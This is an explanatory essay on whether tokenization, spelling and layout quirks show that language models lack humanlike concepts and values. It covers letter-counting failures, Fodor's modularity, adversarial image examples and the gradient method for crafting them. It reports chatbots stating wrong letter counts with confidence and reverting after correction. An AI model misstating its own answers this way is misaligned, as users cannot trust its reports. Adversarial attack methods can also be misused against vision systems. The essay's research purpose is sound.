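# Do tokenization and formatting quirks show that language models lack human concepts and values?

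## How text reaches a language model, and where the quirks arise

A large language model is a program that writes by predicting, one small piece at a time, what comes next in a text. Developers train these models on very large amounts of human writing, and the models can then answer questions, write software and hold conversations. They also make mistakes that few literate adults would make. In the best-known example, even the largest models used to answer "two" when users asked how many r's are in "strawberry".

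Letter-counting errors are not limited to "strawberry". Conde, Martínez and colleagues (2025), in *Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?*, asked OpenAI's model GPT-4o the same question about 7,790 English words and got a wrong count for 1,188 of them, or 15.25%. Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, report that in November 2025 the leading chatbots answered the question about "strawberry" correctly but still went wrong on slight variations, such as a made-up word or "strawberry" with an extra r. They found these examples by hand in a few attempts, so the examples show that the weakness persisted in those models but not how common it was. Hou, Hu and Zhang, in *SubTokenTest*, point out that practical tasks, such as reading a structured table or a map drawn in text characters, require the same fine-grained grasp of the input.

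A language model that can explain photosynthesis may still miscount the three r's in "strawberry". It may have ordinary concepts but limited access to the letters in words, or all of its processing may resemble human thought only when the input is familiar. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what happens to text on its way into the model.

### From text to the next token

Before text reaches GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, a fixed program called the tokenizer cuts it into tokens. A token is a chunk of text, often a word or part of one, that the model receives as a single numbered unit. *Let’s Build the GPT Tokenizer* (2025) shows that "Hello world" becomes two tokens, numbered 15496 and 995. The model receives only these numbers, not the letters.

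The network uses these numbers only to look up rows in a table. GPT-2's table has 50,257 rows, one for each token in its vocabulary, and here the network looks up rows 15496 and 995. Each row is a long list of numbers called an embedding (1,536 numbers in the largest of the small models that Rabe and colleagues trained). The rows start random. Training adjusts them to improve the network's predictions, and tokens that occur in similar surroundings tend to end up with similar rows.

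The embeddings then pass through a stack of layers, from about a dozen to 96 or more. At every layer, the network holds one list of numbers for each token position, called that position's hidden state. Each layer first uses attention to mix in information from earlier positions, then transforms each list on its own. So the hidden state for "world" begins as the embedding of that token alone, and a few layers later it also carries the information that "Hello" came before it. Researchers looking for a model's concepts usually search for patterns in these hidden states.

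After the last layer, the network converts the hidden state at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary. It turns these scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Lecture slides from Stanford (2025) give the example "So long and thanks for all". Every token in the vocabulary receives a probability, even "aardvark", and the program then picks one, here "the". It adds the chosen token to the end of the input and runs the whole computation again.

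### How a tokenizer gets its vocabulary

Most of the odd splits come from the method used to build the vocabulary. A common method, byte-pair encoding, starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent pair of neighbours. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate it with the six-word corpus "set new new renew reset renew". The starting vocabulary is the space and the letters e, n, r, s, t and w. Each space counts as part of the word after it, and merges cannot cross word boundaries. The first three merges go as follows.

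| Merge | Pair | Occurrences | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | n + e | 4 | ne |
| 2 | ne + w | 4 | new |
| 3 | space + r | 3 | r with a leading space |

When two pairs tie, as they do at the first and third merges, the algorithm takes one of them. The fourth merge adds an e to the last token in the table, producing the prefix "re-", a real unit of English that the procedure found only by counting pairs.

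The tokenizer splits new text into characters, then applies the merges in the order it learned them. With the three merges above, the unseen word "renews" and the space before it become four tokens: r with its space, e, new, and s. The same text is always split the same way, because how often a pair occurs in the new text makes no difference. This standard split is called the canonical tokenization. The single letters r-e-n-e-w-s are also valid tokens that spell the word, but the tokenizer never produces that sequence on its own. Any such alternative is called non-canonical.

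In practice, tokenizers perform tens of thousands of merges and end with vocabularies of 50,000 to 200,000 tokens; GPT-4o's has about 200,000. They usually operate on bytes, the units in which computers store characters, so they can encode text in any script. They turn most common English words into single tokens and split rarer words into pieces.

Token boundaries often don't match the parts of words that carry meaning. Haslett, in *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, gives the example of "detokenization", which GPT-4, GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3 all split into "det", "oken" and "ization", breaking up the word "token". GPT-4's tokenizer splits "encodings" into "enc" and "odings", but "ENCODINGS" into "EN", "COD" and "INGS". Long tokens can also hide the parts that words share. In all three models, "government", "governance" and "governor" are single tokens, so they have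 no "govern" token in common.

According to legoktm's *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (2024), GPT-4's tokenizer splits lower-case "strawberry" at the start of a text into the tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", numbered 496, 675 and 15717. Capitalizing the word, or putting a space or bracket before it, can change the split. Rabe and colleagues list sixteen such variants, which together use 22 distinct tokens.

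Tokenizers generally split words in other languages into more pieces than English words, because English dominates the text from which developers build most vocabularies. Jurafsky and Martin compare a sentence from a Spanish recipe with its English translation under GPT-4o's tokenizer. The 14 English words become 18 tokens, punctuation included, while the 16 Spanish words become 33. The tokenizer splits even a basic word like "hondo" (deep) into "h" and "ondo".

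### Why the network has to learn its letters

The number 15717 doesn't indicate that "berry" contains two r's, so the network has to learn this from its training text, much as it learns the capital of Peru. People write about capitals, but Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) observe in *The Strawberry Problem* that they almost never mention the letters inside a word, since any reader can see them. The mutual information between a word's spelling and the surrounding text is close to zero, which means the context gives almost no clue to the letters.

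Cosma and colleagues trained small models on 19 artificial editing tasks, such as removing a given letter from every word or reversing the words of a sentence. The models learned the tasks that depended on knowledge of letters suddenly and late in training, and even later when the vocabulary was larger. Most of the experiments used random strings instead of real words, which isolates the effect of tokenization but makes the exact timing a poor guide to large commercial models.

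Rabe and colleagues counted eleven entries for the word "apple" in GPT-4's vocabulary. Versions with capitals or leading spaces each need their own entry, and the network must learn the spelling for each one. When the researchers built the spelling of every token into its embedding, their models reached the same prediction quality as ordinary ones with about 8% less computation. They tested models with up to roughly 800 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and the reduction may not carry over to much larger ones.

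Models still learn a good deal of spelling. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) gave four mid-sized models three worked examples and asked them to spell out single tokens of five letters or more. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 spelled 94.41% of its tokens correctly, while Amber, which has a much smaller vocabulary, spelled 58.86% correctly.

They then looked for where the letters were stored, using probes, which are small separate classifiers that predict a token's first, second or later letter from the numbers inside the network. Probes given only the embedding recovered the first letter more than 80% of the time in three of the four models, and their accuracy fell with each later letter. Probes given hidden states from the upper layers recovered letters at every position almost perfectly. In Llama 3, accuracy jumped a little before the halfway point of the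 layers.

The network therefore largely reconstructs spelling as it processes the text. However, the later probes read the hidden state from which the model was about to write the letter in question, so their high accuracy in the top layers partly reflects the model's upcoming output. Hiraoka and Inui also note that, puzzlingly, models able to spell a whole token often fail to name the letter at a given position. Tokenization is also the usual explanation for miscounted letters, although *CharBench* (2025), a benchmark of character-level tasks, disputes that it is the main cause.

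### Chat formatting is made of tokens too

The network receives a conversation between a user and a chatbot as one long sequence. Special tokens, which ordinary text does not produce, mark where each message begins and ends, and a role label identifies whose message it is.

OpenAI documents the scheme for gpt-oss, a family of models it released for anyone to run. Suppose a user types "What is 2 + 2?". The software first adds token 200006, which opens a message, then the label "user", then token 200008, which separates the label from the content. The question follows, and token 200007 closes the message. The software then adds another opening token and the label "assistant", and the model replies by continuing the sequence.

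The scheme has five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. When instructions conflict, the model should follow them in that order of priority. Because the instructions, labels and question all arrive in the same input, training has to teach the network to treat the same sentence differently depending on the label before it. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss "will not work correctly" without this format.

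Questions that ask for a judgment work in the same way. The Stanford slides show how to classify a sentence as positive or negative by giving the model the text 'The sentiment of the sentence "I like Jackie Chan" is:' and seeing which word it ranks as likely to come next. In a multiple-choice test, the candidates may be the labels A, B, C and D. The answer comes from comparing the probabilities of a few tokens, and those probabilities depend on the entire sequence before them, including line breaks and the order of the options.

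### Three kinds of quirk

An input-level quirk is a failure triggered by how a text is split into tokens, spelled or formatted, rather than by what it says. All three kinds can arise in the pathway described above.

- **Cutting.** The same characters can reach the network as different tokens, or as a token it hardly met in training (a glitch token), and the output becomes erratic.
- **Spelling.** The task turns on letters that the tokens conceal, as in counting r's, or a misspelling replaces a familiar token with unfamiliar fragments.
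- **Layout.** The wording of a question stays the same while its role markers, answer labels, line breaks or order change, and the answer changes with them.

*From Language Models over Tokens to Language Models over Characters* (2024) describes an everyday case of badly split text, which it calls the prompt boundary problem. Tokenizers usually attach a space to the word after it. If a user ends a prompt with a stray space, the prompt looks the same to them, but the space becomes its own token, and the model has to continue from a sequence that was rare in its training text.

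The categories overlap in practice. Capitalizing a letter changes the spelling and can also change where the text is split into tokens, and an extra line break changes the layout and can also add a token. The categories are still worth separating, because errors in counting letters and in weighing moral options could have quite different causes, even if both begin with the form of the input.

### Two hypotheses at stake

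How much these quirks matter depends on what people hope to get from training on human text. Alignment by default is the hypothesis that ordinary training on human data gives AI systems acceptable values without a special solution. "Alignment" means that a system's aims fit with what people want. If the hypothesis holds, a model trained on enough human writing will mostly treat cruelty or fraud as people do.

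The natural abstraction hypothesis holds that many different learners will arrive at roughly the same concepts because the structure of the world makes those concepts useful. Trees, for example, resemble one another in so many ways that almost any system that has to make predictions about them does better by grouping them together. If the hypothesis is right, a network could share the concept of a tree with people, and perhaps that of a promise, even though it is built very differently.

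A language model might have human concepts without human values. For example, it might have the ordinary human concept of cruelty but no disposition to avoid being cruel. The hypotheses that models have human concepts and that they have human values are both about what the network computes after the tokenizer has converted the text into tokens, so the quirks count against them only to the extent that they impair that computation.

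## The case that the quirks are limits of perception

The peripheral view holds that input-level quirks are limits of perception and don't affect the model's concepts and values, much as colour blindness doesn't affect a person's understanding of fruit. Its defenders assume that a model has a conceptual core, a set of representations of meaning that it uses whatever the surface form of its input. They attribute the quirks to the information that reaches this core.

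### The argument from missing letters

In *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Long (2025) traces several well-known weaknesses of language models to their lack of direct access to what they have to reason about. GPT-4o, for example, receives "strawberry" with a space before it as the single token 101830. Long first wrote that the model could give the number of r's only by memorizing that this token has three. He later withdrew this as too strong, because a model could also memorize the spelling or other facts that imply the count. He still maintains that the model cannot count the characters in its input.

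Rare tokens make better test cases, since few texts spell them out. "Riedenheit", the tail of the German word for contentment, is a single token in GPT-4o's vocabulary, and Long reports that ChatGPT could neither spell it nor reverse it. But the failure depended on small details of the prompt. With a space in front instead of a quotation mark, the tokenizer splits the fragment into three more common pieces, and ChatGPT spelled it correctly, as one would expect on the peripheral view. But ChatGPT also seemed to spell the single token correctly when Long asked "Can you spell 'riedenheit' letter-by-letter?", so the network had apparently stored the spelling and could use it to answer some questions but not others.

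Long's other examples come from arithmetic and images. GPT-3 received "2020" as one token but had to write the answer to 2020 + 1 as two tokens, "20" and "21". The number of digits per token varied almost at random between numbers. Newer tokenizers use digit tokens of fixed length and group them from the right, so that the powers of ten line up, and newer models are good at sums. Anthropic's model Claude failed a visual puzzle when Long supplied screenshots, then solved it when he typed out the same grid with one token per pixel. These cases are suggestive, but the second is a single puzzle, and much more than digit tokens changed between GPT-3 and its successors.

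No defender sets out the whole argument in one place. Assembled from several of them, it runs like this:

1. The network receives token numbers, so it has no direct access to the letters of a text.
2. Input-level quirks arise where a task depends on what the tokens hide, or where an unusual cut or layout gives the network a signal it rarely met in training.
3. When the same content arrives in a form the network can use, the model handles it competently.
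4. A failure that better input removes does not show that the model lacks the competence in question.
5. The competence that remains consists of humanlike concepts, along with whatever humanlike values training has instilled.

Conclusion: input-level quirks are no reason to doubt that a model has humanlike concepts and values.

The argument depends heavily on the fifth premise, because the first four could all be true of a system that used very strange concepts competently.

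The third premise has some experimental support. Different token sequences can spell the same text, and *Say Anything but This* (2026) attributes certain reasoning failures to models not reliably treating those sequences as equivalent. The researchers deny that missing knowledge or insufficient size explains these failures. When they masked token IDs to suppress the misleading representations, the models often showed reasoning ability that those representations had hidden. However, the researchers also call the fault a "fundamental architectural constraint", which does not fit well with the view that it is a defect at the edge of the system.

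*TASE* (2025), a benchmark on the structure of text, offers support for what it calls the "tokenizer blindness" hypothesis. Nearly all the models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, scored close to zero at reordering tokens. But the strongest models of the time, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted occurrences almost as well as humans. Blindness to the units of text should have lowered scores on both tasks, so the reordering task's complicated constraints may explain the near-zero scores as much as the tokenizer does.

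### Fodor's division between perceiving and thinking

The philosopher Jerry Fodor's book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) is a classic statement of the idea that perception can go wrong while thought stays sound. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), Fodor distinguished input systems from central systems. Input systems, which handle perception and language, turn sensory signals into hypotheses about the world. Central systems use those hypotheses to form beliefs and make decisions.

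Fodor argued that input systems are modules. He listed nine typical features of a module, including speed and automatic operation, but the most important is informational encapsulation. An encapsulated system can use only its current input and its own store of information, not the rest of what the person knows. Central systems are not encapsulated, because in principle anything a person knows may bear on what else to believe.

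His favourite evidence was the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads at their ends point in opposite directions. Viewers who measure the lines with a ruler learn that they are equal, but the lines still look unequal because that knowledge does not reach the visual system. Some patients with brain injuries lose all colour vision or the ability to recognize faces but are otherwise cognitively normal. A person can therefore have a dramatic failure of perception and still think normally, and on the peripheral view the same is true of language models.

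A language model fits this scheme only partly. The tokenizer is encapsulated, since nothing the network computes can change how it splits a word. But it makes no inferences about the world, and it loses no information, because a program can turn the token numbers back into the exact text. Fodor would have classed it as a transducer, a device that, like the retina, only converts a signal into a usable form. The network itself has to do the work of an input system, getting from fragments to words, and its attention brings in context from the first layer on.

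Human perception may also be less sealed off than Fodor thought. If a cough covers the first sound of "*eel is on the axle", listeners hear "wheel", but they hear "peel" if the sentence ends in "orange" instead. Fodor's critics take this as evidence that context affects speech perception, and how far such effects go is still debated. The peripheral view is compatible with some influence from context, because it requires only a front end that can fail while the rest of the system works normally.

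### When failure hides competence

In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) defend the fourth premise without relying on modules. They start by distinguishing competence, what a system can do under ideal conditions, from performance, what it does on a test. A student who knows the material may fail an exam from nerves. Researchers often warn that a model may score well without real competence, but they seldom consider that a competent model may score badly. Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the mistake of assuming that failure on a test of some competence always means the competence is missing.

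They describe three kinds of obstacle that can produce such failures in language models:

- The test may demand something extra. Hu and Frank asked models which of two sentences was better English, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". Models often did better when the researchers skipped the question and simply compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences.
- The model may not get enough computation. One experimental model had to fill the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in mason jars and "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few internal steps it favoured "jars". With more steps it settled on "glow sticks".
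- Another process may interfere. Small networks trained on modular addition (the arithmetic of a clock face) had already formed a general method, but memorized answers went on spoiling their results until later training removed them.

Their most relevant case involves counting. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match or beat the average person at letter analogies such as "If ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell repeated the test with a shuffled alphabet, found that the models did worse, and concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. People also have to keep track of positions, but they can look back at the alphabet as they go.

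An excuse like this could cover any failure, so Millière and Rathkopf set two conditions for using it. The extra demand must lower performance, and it must be conceptually independent of the competence the test is meant to measure. Miscounting the r's in "strawberry" easily qualifies if the competence is knowing what a strawberry is, since many people who cannot spell know what one is.

The second condition is harder to apply to values. Suppose a model condemns an act when "wrong" is option A and excuses it when "wrong" is option B. The order of the options is morally irrelevant, so its effect looks like an auxiliary obstacle. But holding a value arguably includes giving the same verdict when nothing morally relevant has changed. If so, the instability is a flaw in the competence being tested and cannot be set aside as interference.

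Millière and Rathkopf don't support the fifth premise either. They criticize "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model lacks real competence whenever it solves a problem differently from people. A network that learned a general method of addition would be competent at addition even if no human added that way. They even expect that research on language models might eventually require new categories of cognition. They defend the claim that models are competent, but leave open whether the competence is humanlike.

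### Does the model know what it cannot see?

Colour-blind adults usually know they are colour-blind and can ask someone else whether a light is red or green, but language models used to give wrong letter counts with complete confidence. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024) reproduces the novelist John Scalzi's complaint that a chatbot would dispute the correct count, accept it after some persuasion, and then repeat the wrong answer in the same conversation.

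Like the Müller-Lyer illusion, the error in Scalzi's example survived correction. But a person who has measured the lines will say they are equal, even though they still look unequal. The illusion supports Fodor's division because the person's belief differs from the appearance. In Scalzi's example, the stated answer itself reverted, so the exchange gives no sign of a separate, corrected belief. This is only an anecdote about a 2024 chatbot, though.

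Commenters under *LLMs Can't See Pixels or Characters* objected that being unable to see letters doesn't explain the mistakes. A person who hears the question about "strawberry" can't see the letters either, but can recall the spelling and count. One commenter got GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to do the same by telling it to write one letter per line and keep a running count. The same commenter got it to reverse "riedenheit" with a seven-step prompt that had it think of five words containing the fragment, spell them, spell the fragment, number its letters, and then reverse them. Without such instructions, the model answered from memory, with no sign that it recognized the question called for spelling and counting, though it could do both.

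The "riedenheit" result is weaker evidence than it appears, because GPT-3.5 predates GPT-4o's tokenizer and may have received the fragment in several pieces, but the "strawberry" result is enough to support the objection. Hou and colleagues, whose benchmark tries to separate perceptual accuracy from complex reasoning, also found that large models trained to reason at length could partly compensate for not perceiving letters. These models used an extreme number of tokens to do so, and their performance rose and then fell as the reasoning grew longer. Spelling words out therefore helps, but learning to reason at length does not by itself make a model reliable at reading letters.

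If the commenters are right, the quirks are partly failures of self-knowledge. That is a problem for the peripheral view, because judging when to trust one's first answer seems much more like thinking than perceiving.

Jacob Pfau replies in *A null hypothesis for explaining LLM pathologies* that nearly all the text in a model's training data comes from people with ordinary human abilities, such as good eyesight and a memory that carries over from one day to the next. The model learns to write as they do, so by default it behaves as if it had their abilities. Pfau points out that people make the same mistake. Someone with colour blindness or aphantasia (the inability to form mental images) may not realize for years that others are different, and may find out only from a targeted test. Models would likewise need training on each ability before their confidence matched their performance. Pfau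 concludes that silly failures are, in almost all cases, only very weak evidence against the current approach to AI.

On this account, the model's confidence is a side effect of learning from humans, and explaining it doesn't require strange concepts. The account also fits the uneven way such faults disappear. Pfau considers them mostly fixed for vision in Google's Gemini 3, but not for memory across conversations. But he proposes the idea as a default explanation for any surprising failure, which makes it hard to test. Even if he is right, learning from human text has given the model a false picture of itself. A commenter on Pfau's post suggests that some apparent misalignment may come from models acting on abilities they don't have.

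### No wall between periphery and core

The human analogy also assumes that perception and thought are separate, as the eyes and brain are. In a language model, training adjusts the embeddings together with the rest of the network, using the same measure of error, so no stage builds one part to perceive and another to think. Only the tokenizer is separate, and because developers fix it before training, it determines the pieces from which the network has to build its concepts. "Government" and "governor" share no token in several models, so those models have to learn that the words are related from how people use them. A closer human parallel may be someone who has had unusual eyesight from birth and whose ideas of the visible world developed around it.

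Research on illusions gives defenders a partial answer. McCauley and Henrich (2006), in *Susceptibility to the Müller-Lyer Illusion*, distinguish a visual system shaped by years of experience from one that a person's current beliefs can influence. Susceptibility to the illusion varies with culture and age, and some hunter-gatherers from the Kalahari are almost immune. Upbringing therefore seems to shape how people see the lines, even though adults who know about the illusion can't switch it off. Similarly, the whole network is trained together as the model develops, but it does not follow that a badly split word disturbs the finished model's concept of a strawberry.

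The brain has no sharp internal boundaries either. An area that researchers once considered specific to faces also responds to cars and birds, yet brain injuries can still damage one ability and spare others. So the lack of a built-in boundary doesn't refute the peripheral view, but its defenders can't simply assume the separation. Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside the model as the most direct way to find out whether an auxiliary obstacle is the cause.

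### Four predictions

If the quirks are limits of perception, four things should be true of language models.

1. The network recovers words early. A familiar word in an unfamiliar cut should start out as a different set of embeddings, but within the first layers its hidden states should come to resemble those of the normal version. Differences that lasted into the later layers and changed what the model did with the word's meaning would count against the view.

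2. Changing the front end cures the fault. A model that reads characters should count letters well with an otherwise similar network. Such a model is expensive to run, since a token covers about four characters on average. The test also has to allow for learning: one of Long's commenters points out that a person blind from birth doesn't see normally as soon as surgery has repaired their eyes, so feeding single letters to a model that grew up on tokens is not a fair trial. If errors persist even after proper retraining, they have another source, and *CharBench* already links miscounts more closely to how often a letter occurs than to tokenization.

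3. Moral judgments survive surface changes. A model that condemns a fraud should go on condemning it when someone adds a line break or swaps the answer labels. Layout is the hardest of the quirks for the peripheral view to explain, because here the tokens hide nothing. The network receives every word of the question and every label, so a changed verdict can't be due to missing information. Defenders would have to put it down to an extra task demand or to interference.

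4. Training on surface patterns leaves values alone. If a developer trains a model further on some quirk of spelling or format with no moral content, its answers to moral questions should stay as they were. Because further training can adjust the whole network, nothing in the architecture guarantees this. It would have to be true because the network had learned to keep form and values apart.

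## The case that the quirks reveal an alien way of thinking

Defenders of the alien-cognition view take input-level quirks as signs that models have concepts or reasoning unlike those of humans. They accept that models usually answer as a sensible person would, but they think this is weak evidence about how a model works, because a learned rule can agree with human judgment on nearly every ordinary input and still be a different rule.

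Suppose a network is trained to sort photographs into birds and everything else until its labels match people's, and developers then test it on similar photographs. Many different rules would pass. One might group pictures roughly as people do. Another might agree with people on normal photographs but, on unusual ones, include obvious non-birds and exclude obvious birds. Developers would therefore need unusual photographs to tell which rule the network had learned. On this view, strangely split words and unusual layouts test a language model in the same way.

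*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a fictional dialogue on LessWrong, gives a reason to expect a mismatch. One character, Doomimir, argues that messy tasks, unlike modular arithmetic, have no unique solution, so whatever solution training finds will have "weird squiggles" around unusual inputs, even if it appears to work. Recognizing birds and recognizing cruelty are both messy tasks in this sense.

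### Krueger's argument and a reader's question

David Scott Krueger, who has argued about the risks of AI for more than twelve years, applies this reasoning to trust. When a person passes the bar exam, we can infer a good deal about them that the exam didn't test, because we know what human lawyers are like. Krueger thinks we can infer much less when an AI passes.

In a blog post, Krueger relies mainly on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered so that a model misreads them although people see no relevant change. He takes these cases to suggest that AIs have "alien concepts", which depend on features of the data that people find incoherent or can't perceive at all. He adds that the problem remains even when a model otherwise seems to grasp a concept well, and that people generally can't predict how the model will go wrong.

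A reader asked whether these failures come from alien concepts or only from a different way of processing sensory input. The reader thought a sensory difference might be fixable and was less likely to lead to misbehaviour, while alien concepts would be a more serious and perhaps intractable mismatch. Krueger called this a good point and said he wasn't aware of research on the question as phrased.

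His answer leaves a gap in the argument, because the alien-cognition view and the peripheral view disagree about the reader's question. An adversarial example shows that a model and a person responded differently to the same input, but it doesn't show at what stage they diverged. Research on images comes closest to answering the question.

### How a gradient finds an adversarial image

The best-known adversarial example dates from 2015. As Predictive Analytics World recounts, Ian Goodfellow and his colleagues at Google had a network that correctly identified a photograph of a panda. After they added a small amount of carefully calculated noise, people couldn't see any difference, but the network confidently classified the animal as a gibbon.

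The mathematics used to train a network also makes such noise easy to find. During training, a program calculates how the network's error would change if each parameter were slightly larger or smaller. The result, called the gradient, gives the direction in which to adjust the parameters. Zack M. Davis (2024), in *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, points out that the same calculation works for the pixels. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed, calculates whether to make each pixel slightly lighter or darker to increase the error, and changes all the pixels at once.

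Tiny changes to an image can fool a classifier because their effects add up. Suppose a classifier's score for "panda" is a weighted sum of the 150,528 colour values in a small photograph (224 × 224 pixels, with three colours each). Each value lies between 0 and 1, and each weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. If an attacker moves every value by 1/255 (one brightness step) in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by 150,528 × 0.01 ÷ 255, or about 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by only about 0.015. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but for changes this small they often behave enough like one for the attack to succeed.

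The misclassified panda supports the alien-cognition view better than the miscounted letters in "strawberry" do. A tokenizer hides letters from a language model, but the image classifier receives the value of every pixel, so missing information can't explain its mistake.

### Patterns that networks use and people miss

One early explanation was that the networks had simply overfitted, which means that they had learned accidental details of their training pictures and behaved arbitrarily elsewhere. But an image designed to fool one network often fools others too, and may even get the same wrong answer from them. As Davis argues, separate, hastily written programs are unlikely to share a bug. (A commenter replied that programmers solving the same puzzle often do make the same mistake.)

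*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) proposed that the networks were responding to real patterns in the data. The paper defines a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, such as a measure of how furry it looks. The definitions below assume two classes, labelled *y* = 1 and *y* = −1.

- **Useful:** the feature correlates with the correct label, so the average of *y* · *f*(*x*) is above zero.
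- **Robustly useful:** the average stays above zero even after an adversary makes the most damaging small change allowed to each image.
- **Useful but non-robust:** the feature predicts the label on ordinary images, but small changes can destroy or reverse the correlation.

Standard training rewards an image classifier for using any feature that correlates with the label, so a texture too fine for people to notice is as useful as a tail or a pair of ears if it predicts the label equally well.

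To test the idea, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training picture until a standard classifier assigned it to another class they had chosen. For example, they altered a picture of a dog until the classifier labelled it a cat. People still saw a dog, but the researchers labelled the picture "cat" in a new training set. They then trained a new classifier on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones.

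| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten classes and Restricted ImageNet has nine, so guessing would be right 10% or 11% of the time. The new classifiers had learned to recognize real cats from pictures in which people saw no cats. They did far better than chance even in the last row, where every dog might be labeled "cat", so the visible content consistently pointed to the wrong answer.

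This is strong evidence that a network can sort pictures into human categories using patterns that people can't see. It also makes the network look less defective, because those patterns do predict the answer. Ilyas and colleagues call adversarial examples a "fundamentally *human* phenomenon", since people find them surprising only because of their own idea of which pictures are similar.

The result is some evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, but it doesn't refute it. The hypothesis predicts that different learners will find the same concepts, and the networks did seem to find the same patterns, though some were patterns that humans don't use. When the researchers trained five network designs on the altered pictures, the designs that learned most from them were also the most easily fooled by images made to mislead the original network.

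Later papers disagree about how foreign those features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them respond to small but highly predictive parts of things people do see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. In that case, the network's idea of a cat would give too much weight to some details but still be recognizable. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether the features are truly useful, because if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

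Some adversarial examples don't involve such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots specific to one set of network weights. Ilyas and colleagues had allowed for this possibility. A blind spot found in only one network is poor evidence of an alien concept, so anyone who argues from an odd failure should first check whether other models share it.

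### Yudkowsky and Christiano on "squiggles"

Davis quotes a 2018 exchange in which two writers on AI safety, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, disagreed about whether better training would remove these faults. Yudkowsky expected "weird squiggles" in whatever gradient-based training produced, where special inputs would look like ordinary examples but break the intended labelling. He didn't think any realistic increase in computing power would remove the squiggles, and he expected a sufficiently powerful intelligence to be able to find them.

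Christiano thought the squiggles had a more mundane cause. A network probably has to be larger and learn from more data to classify every slight variation of a picture correctly than to get most of them right. He expected adversarial training to work with a large enough network and enough data.

Adversarial training changes what the network has to learn. Ordinary training minimizes the average error on the original pictures. In adversarial training, a program searches before each adjustment for the small change to the training picture, within a fixed limit, that causes the greatest error. It then adjusts the network to give the right answer for the altered picture. This minimizes the average of these worst errors.

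Yudkowsky, then, thinks the strange boundaries are inherent to the method, while Christiano thinks more resources could remove them. If Christiano is right, adversarial examples show only that a network hasn't finished learning a human concept, not that it has learned an alien one.

An experiment with handwritten digits gave Christiano some support. Aleksander Madry and colleagues trained a classifier adversarially, then searched for the smallest changes to the images that would still alter its answers. The changes now made sense to people. Erasing part of the loop of a 9 turned it into a 7 or a 4, and erasing part of the left side of an 8 turned it into a 3. The researchers warned that other kinds of attack could still succeed.

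### When the same changes alter what people see

The most important reply to the argument from images is an experiment on people. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) asked whether human vision is as stable as people assume when they contrast it with neural networks. They used standard and adversarially trained versions of the same image classifier to design small changes to pictures. Online volunteers then saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose one of nine categories, such as dog, frog or crab.

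Changes designed with the standard classifier had almost no effect on people, as earlier studies had found. With an adversarially trained classifier, the largest changes tested led people to give answers that didn't match the original category about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular new category, people chose it about 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Blending in a picture from the new category did no better than leaving the image alone. Showing the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds made little difference to the results.

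The researchers measured the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the colour values. The largest change was 30, while two ordinary pictures from the same collection typically differ by about 130. Random noise of size 30 doesn't affect people's judgments. So some small changes can turn what people see as a dog into what they see as a cat, and researchers had missed them because they were searching with the wrong networks.

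This weakens the alien-cognition argument, because small changes can flip human categories too, and the adversarially trained network was good at predicting which changes would do so. But people typically needed changes about twice as large as the network did. The changes were also visible, unlike the noise in the panda image. People reported the new animal because they could see it. The experiment shows that the network's and people's category boundaries can be brought closer together, but it doesn't show that they coincide.

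Davis took the result as a clue that the squiggles can be removed, though he thought it might still be too early to tell. A commenter on his post replied that adversarial training only treats the symptoms by making a network rely less on certain features. The commenter added that the method requires a list of the changes an adversary may make and the correct answer for each altered example. Developers can assume that a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after a tiny change in its pixels, but they have no equally simple rule for which changes to a situation leave its moral character the same.

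Commenters also disagreed about whether scale alone brings models closer to human vision. When shape and texture conflict, people go by shape 96% of the time, and one very large vision model did so 87% of the time, more than any model before it. One commenter considered this a natural effect of size. Another suspected that researchers had been adjusting their models to match people on this measure.

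### Current models that read images

These experiments used classifiers much narrower than today's multimodal models, which can answer questions about images. The newer models have the same weakness. In *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception*, Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar (2026) altered pictures so that Qwen3-VL would describe a different picture. They changed no colour value by more than 4/255 (1.6%) of the full range.

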